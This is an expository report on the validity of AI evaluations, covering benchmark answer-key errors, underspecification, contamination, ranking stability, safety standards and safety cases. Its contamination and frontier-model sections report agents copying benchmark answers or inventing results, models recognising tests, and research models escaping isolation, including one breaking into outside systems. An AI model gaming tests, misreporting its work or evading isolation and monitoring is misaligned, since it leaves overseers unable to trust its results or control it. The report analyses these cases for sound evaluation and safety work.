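Calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes a competent agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in every task and does complete 90% of them. If all its work on the 24 faulty tasks is marked wrong, it passes only about 23 of the 50 tasks, or 47%. Its confidence is then 43 points above its measured pass rate, and its calibration score falls from 1 to 0.57.

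Average consistency and robustness hardly changed. With a wrong answer key, an agent that completes a task every time can be marked as failing every time, which is equally consistent. Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change in conditions, and the faulty tasks lower both.

Removing tasks might also have left an easier set. Cuadron and colleagues instead corrected the tasks and kept all 50, then tested three models from 2025 on both versions, averaging over three runs:

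| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. The original scores were within 6 points of one another, too close to rank the models on only 50 tasks. The errors therefore mainly hid a gap of about 20 points between GPT-5 and Qwen3. Some of the improvement may come from the more detailed instructions, which could have made the tasks easier as well as clearer.

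The vendor blog Future AGI reports that a 2026 successor, tau-3-bench, includes more than 75 further task fixes. Anyone comparing two tau-bench scores therefore needs to know which version each agent was tested on.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a test with a perfect answer key can fail to distinguish between networks that will behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that score equally well on held-out data.

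A bicycle classifier with two weights shows how this happens. Let s be 1 if a picture contains the shape of a bicycle and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if it shows a road and 0 otherwise. The network computes w₁s + w₂r and outputs "bicycle" if the result is above 0.5. Suppose that in both the training data and the held-out test, every bicycle picture shows a road and no other picture does. Then s always equals r, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

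Because the two inputs are always equal in training, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If w₁ starts at 0.5 and w₂ at −0.1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the starting values are swapped, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks score 100% on the held-out test. For a bicycle in a field, where s = 1 and r = 0, the network with w₁ = 0.8 gives the right answer and the one with w₁ = 0.2 misses the bicycle.

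D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, varying only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
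| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The accuracy of two copies typically differs by about 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 2.7 points on pixelated ones. Average accuracy falls much more, from 76% to 20%, but that drop affects every copy and isn't caused by underspecification, which explains only why some copies lose more accuracy than others.

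This distinction affects the remedy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks also help the network on the held-out test, retraining with a new random seed would probably produce another network that relies on them. By contrast, when a training procedure is underspecified, some of the networks it produces may already behave well, and developers can look for them with stress tests, which measure performance under chosen conditions.

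The medical and language experiments gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of them had almost identical calibration on images from the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. In another experiment, language networks were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate at identifying whom a pronoun referred to, but they varied widely in how much they relied on occupational stereotypes. The correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The evidence on skin types was weaker because chance could explain most of the variation between networks.

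Later work has looked for ways to detect and limit the problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method by Hinns and colleagues that compares explanations of networks trained by the same procedure. If the explanations differ, the networks have probably learned different rules. The paper itself studies a prostate cancer risk model and what happens when its predictions violate clinicians' expectations. Some of the techniques it draws on constrain the shape of the learned function, for example by requiring that predicted risk never fall as a certain measurement rises. Such a constraint supplies part of the missing specification, but writing it requires medical knowledge.

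### Tests that models have seen or recognise

A benchmark becomes contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the test and solves the remaining questions with probability p, its expected score is

m + (1 − m)p

A model that solves 70% of new tasks and remembers half the test will therefore score 85%. The airline could not tell this model from one that solves 85% of new tasks.

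Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Researchers can also adapt to a benchmark without seeing its answers, by keeping the techniques that raise scores on it. As evidence, Bean and colleagues cite a test on which models did significantly worse than on GSM8K, though its new problems were similar.

New questions may be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove contamination. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who recreated ImageNet's test set by following the original procedure. Networks did about 11–14% worse on the new pictures, but the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate networks. Years of adapting to the old test should not have made the gap shrink, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of pictures.

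An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records examples of shortcuts on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results by running code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and acknowledged that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. Another, using DeepSeek-V3, ran into errors and put invented values into the answer file. These cases show that agents can recognise a test and take shortcuts, but not how often they do so.

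To address contamination, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private, generating new ones with a program, and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for in training data. Rabanser and colleagues (2026) also recommend generated tests, partly to stop agents from looking up answers online.

An unfamiliar task can still look like a test, so writing new questions does not solve the problem of models recognising evaluations. If an agent checked the refund policy carefully only when a task looked like a test, its score on a new set of airline tasks would still overstate how well it follows the rules in real use. Developers could detect this by comparing its rate of policy violations in the test with the rate in a random sample of real conversations.

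### Is a ranking enough?

Defenders of benchmarks can concede that absolute scores are unreliable and reply that researchers need only the ranking. Comparing systems this way is close to the original purpose of benchmarks. DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted shared benchmarks in the late 1980s to find out whether the research it funded was making progress on specific problems.

Research on ImageNet supports the defence. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the new pictures but the networks' ranking stayed the same. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained six well-known types of network on ImageNot, a different collection of pictures, and found large falls in accuracy but the same ranking. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) compared 16 networks on other classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the ranking was almost perfectly preserved there, but the correlations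 they quote are only 0.55 overall and 0.86 for large datasets.

D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the 50 ResNet-50 copies' accuracy on ordinary pictures and their accuracy on the altered ones. This seems to contradict the other studies, but the copies were almost tied on ordinary pictures, whereas the networks in those studies spanned years of progress. A plausible reading is that rankings carry over when the differences between models are large but are unreliable for near ties. Differences of a point or two between competing models may well count as near ties.

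Rankings can also be unstable on the original data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from a survey of more than 4,200 families. When researchers resampled the test data, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the resamples. The best model was also of little use for predicting an individual child's grades. It scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction.

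The best model on a benchmark may lack something that users need. GraphCast, a neural network, produced better medium-range weather forecasts than the leading physical system on several WeatherBench measures. But companies that plan electricity supply need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast does not provide this. Its forecasts also become too smooth over longer periods, and common measures penalise errors about rare storms too lightly. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that WeatherBench lets users add their own measures, so an energy company could rank the models by what matters to it.

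There is less evidence about whether rankings of AI agents predict their performance in real work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them, because of what the evaluations measure. This is a reason to doubt such claims, but it does not show that the rankings are wrong.

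A direct test would rank several agents by benchmark score and by the share of real requests they resolve, then compare the two rankings. The airline could do this on a small scale by giving the agents the same random sample of its past requests and having staff judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. This would also show how often each agent succeeds on requests from the airline's own customers, but the airline would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier replaced the model.

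## What standards, law and safety cases ask for

An airline that skips such tests may still have to pay for its agent's mistakes. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The Canadian tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to compensate the customer. A company can take reasonable care without fully specifying what a chatbot may answer or achieving a perfect record. Official texts on AI use similarly open terms, and their practical effect depends on whether they set a threshold, name a test, or leave both to the developer.

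### "Valid and reliable"

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, starting with "valid and reliable", which it treats as necessary for trust. Its definitions of validation and reliability come from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

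Organisations that follow the framework should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and document the limits on how well its results generalise beyond the conditions of development. The framework is voluntary and does not specify a test or a pass mark, so the developers of a pedestrian detector could claim to have followed it after either 300 or 30,000 test encounters.

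The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, is worded more in terms of correctness. It adapts a general software quality model, which lists characteristics that engineers use when they write requirements. One is functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. The standard keeps this characteristic for AI but notes that machine-learning systems usually make some errors, so people have to measure how often the systems are right and wrong. This kind of correctness is a matter of degree, unlike agreement with a specification on every permitted input.

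ISO/IEC 25059 also adds characteristics such as transparency, user controllability and robustness. It defines robustness as how far a system maintains its functional correctness under any circumstances. Nobody can test a detector under every circumstance, so the developer has to choose some, such as rain or a dirty lens. The standard sets no numerical limits, so the developer also has to decide how much accuracy the system may lose under those conditions.

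### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act has the force of law. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. High-risk systems include software for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. Their providers must:

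- state the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies;
- protect it against attacks, including, where appropriate, poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

Providers who break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But Article 15 sets no figure for an appropriate level and specifies no test. It only requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

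A buyer can learn little from a stated accuracy without knowing the test population. The gender-recognition software discussed earlier would be 92% accurate on one mix of faces and 72% on another, so a provider could choose the mix that gave the better figure. The act partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", but the provider initially decides when that is.

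European standards bodies are supposed to make such terms more definite. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. This work has run late. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 in October 2025, covers a provider's quality management rather than how accurate a system must be.

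The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind providers in December 2026.

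Even after those dates, Article 15 will not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. Vehicles have their own approval rules, and the act requires only that the EU take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

### Safety standards for cars

Carmakers have long relied on ISO 26262, a safety standard that covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation occurs, how well the driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

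Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The standard's methods for software include inspecting the source code and measuring structural code coverage. Applied to the code that multiplies a network's weights, neither method shows whether the network recognises a person with an umbrella.

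The standard's focus on malfunctions is a deeper problem. A detector can miss a person carrying an umbrella even when its hardware and software are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to shortcomings in what a system can do and to misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.

Engineers using ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For example, people with umbrellas are an unknown hazard until a test drive shows that the network fails to detect them. The developers can then retrain the network, add a radar or restrict where the car drives. They must show that the risk from known hazards is acceptable and that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough. The standard requires them to set acceptance criteria and decide how much testing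 would show that the criteria are met, but it does not prescribe a universal failure rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including on datasets. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers could follow this guidance, using a framework that covers a dataset from requirements and collection through labelling to maintenance. Under this framework, developers analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm, and link each safety requirement to a measurable property of the dataset and to evidence that the dataset has that property.

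For example, a requirement to detect pedestrians in rain might lead to a test set of 3,000 different people with umbrellas, filmed in at least ten cities, with at most one missing label per 1,000 people. These numbers are invented, and the last one is too lax to support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, even if the detector finds all the labelled people. The labels may omit up to 1 person in 1,000, and the detector is also likely to miss anyone whom the labellers overlooked in heavy rain. The developers would need more accurate labels or a second source, such as a laser scanner.

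Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm wrote their framework because they found that existing standards provide only high-level guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 gives good reasons to examine labels, but developers must decide for themselves how many errors are acceptable.

Another response, recommended by Borg and colleagues, is to surround the network with a safety cage, a separate component that monitors the network and can, for instance, slow the car when the camera image looks unlike the training data. If engineers build the cage from conventional software, they can apply ISO 26262's methods to it more easily than to the network. The cage still has to recognise unfamiliar images, and specifying what counts as unfamiliar can be as hard as specifying what counts as a pedestrian.

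### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

In August 2026 NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing evaluations. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation tests its system through a set of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The public comment period ended on 6 October.

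The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. The airline with a customer-service agent could apply them as follows:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The managers decide that they need to know whether the agent can handle refunds without breaking company policy.
2. **Define and construct.** They choose to count wrong refunds, wrongful refusals and transfers to staff. They plan a benchmark run, conversations with testers who play angry customers, and a trial on real requests.
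3. **Apply and measure.** They run these events and record the results.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** They find that the agent did well overall but that only 12 requests involved group bookings, so they keep group bookings with staff.

The framework contains no list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, a risk consultant, the draft recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, and warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. Marks welcomes this because he has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on a result, he would ask, among other things, what had not been tested.

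The first stage is also where the method is easiest to abuse. If the managers choose shorter waiting times as their only objective, they can complete all four stages without counting any wrong refunds. Someone outside the project would have to point out that the objective was too narrow.

### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Developers who write a safety case have to explain why their evidence is sufficient, which a list of completed tests does not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for the setting in which people will use it. The paper divides a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A short case for the pedestrian detector might look like this, with invented figures:

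| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 7 of the software, on dry roads in town, at up to 50 km/h |
| Claim | The car fails to brake in time for a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters |
| Argument | Only 1 encounter in 1,000 requires emergency braking, and the detector is late in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million |
| Evidence | Fleet records for the first figure, 30,000 randomly sampled encounters without a late detection for the second, and track tests in which the car stops within 21 metres |

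The scope excludes wet roads because the car needs more distance to stop on them. If it can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so detecting a pedestrian at 21 metres would be too late.

The claim could be false even if all the evidence in the table is accurate, because the multiplication assumes that late detection is no more likely when the car has to brake hard. Suppose a person steps out from between parked vans 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The camera has about 0.3 seconds to detect them before the car is 21 metres away, whereas a person on an open pavement may be visible for several seconds. The detector is therefore likely to be late in the encounters that require emergency braking.

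Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. Here, only about 30 of the 30,000 sampled encounters would have required emergency braking, and 30 successes can rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. The evidence therefore supports a claim of about 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, which is a thousand times weaker than the original. To support the original claim, the developers would need about 30,000 emergency encounters without a failure. They would have to stage or simulate most of these, and then justify the claim that they resemble real ones.

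Writing the argument down lets a critic find the faulty step. But the people who write the case want it to succeed, which can bias it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case had missed serious dangers, and that its preparation had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A safety case is therefore more convincing if someone with enough access and independence has tried to refute it.

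### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

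In November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

The argument changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and not yet on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Employees then use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's code, so the argument relies more on alignment tests and automatic classifiers. After release, the company also investigates suspicious accounts.

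Part of the evidence for isolation comes from teams of OpenAI's strongest models, which keep trying to break out. The company can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that figure doesn't include the time before someone gives the order. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

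OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This should remove most of the delay, but it makes the safety case depend more on how often the monitors miss something. In July, one of the company's research models had already got past its isolation and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Before that, a safety case that relied on isolation alone could have been plausible.

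Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the company also decides what counts as enough evidence. The framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its advice. The capability levels determine when safeguards become necessary, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place.

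Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025, is an example of such an argument. It covers ways the model might do serious damage on its own initiative, such as undermining safety research or hiding flaws in code. Anthropic said it had found no sign of consistent dangerous goals, and argued that the model's limited abilities and the company's monitoring made major undetected sabotage unlikely. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The outside evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, but disagreed with parts of the analysis.

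METR's agreement is useful evidence because it came from people who had looked for weak steps in the argument. But Anthropic could not put a failure rate on "very low", because nobody has a record of thousands of comparable models from which to count how many caused a catastrophe. The conclusion depends on expert judgement about whether the tests would have revealed dangerous goals. More tests of the same kind cannot remove that doubt if the model recognises them as tests.

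Outside experts cannot look for such weaknesses without access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

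Laws are starting to require some of this documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by California's law on frontier models and by the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Should a standard set the threshold?

The texts differ more in legal force than in how much they leave open:

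| Text | Force | Threshold | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None | Left to the organisation |
| TEVV-Athlon | Voluntary, draft | None | A procedure for designing them |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with postponed dates | "Appropriate level" | Left to the provider and future standards |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Voluntary | None | Left to the developer |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Integrity levels, with numerical targets for random hardware failures | Specific methods, including code coverage |
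| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | As above | The developer sets it | Guidance, from which the developer chooses |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Company policy | Capability levels, but no figure for acceptable risk | Chosen by the company |

ISO 26262 is the most prescriptive text in the table and fits neural networks worst, which is a good argument for flexible wording. In 2018, researchers were proposing new versions of neuron coverage, but later experiments found little connection between coverage and useful tests. If a standards body had required neuron coverage that year, carmakers might still be generating images to activate neurons.

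NIST gives similar reasons for caution. Its July 2025 *Outline* of a possible TEVV standard puts specific methods in an appendix "given their diversity and, in some cases, lack of maturity". Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, NIST's Dunietz says the standards community had barely worked out how to assure earlier predictive systems when generative models and agents arrived.

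The right threshold also depends on the use. A detector that counts pedestrians for a shop can miss one in 50 without hurting anyone, so a single limit for all detectors would be either far too strict for the shop or far too lax for a detector in a car.

These arguments are stronger against requiring the same test for every system than against requiring any threshold. If a requirement sets no threshold, a developer can run 300 encounters without a failure and call the result appropriate, although it supports only a failure rate below 1 in 100. The developer can also choose a threshold after seeing the results. Outside checks may not catch this, because the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses.

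A standard could exclude much weak evidence without setting a threshold itself. It could require developers to state their threshold before testing, report how many independent trials they ran and how many failed, and give an outside reviewer enough access to challenge their argument. These rules would apply equally to cameras in shops and in cars.

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when a system changes. To put this into practice, they propose a "reliability case", a written argument that includes the operating conditions, metrics, test results and the changes that trigger a new assessment. For the pedestrian detector, those changes could include retraining the network, replacing the camera or moving to a city with snow.
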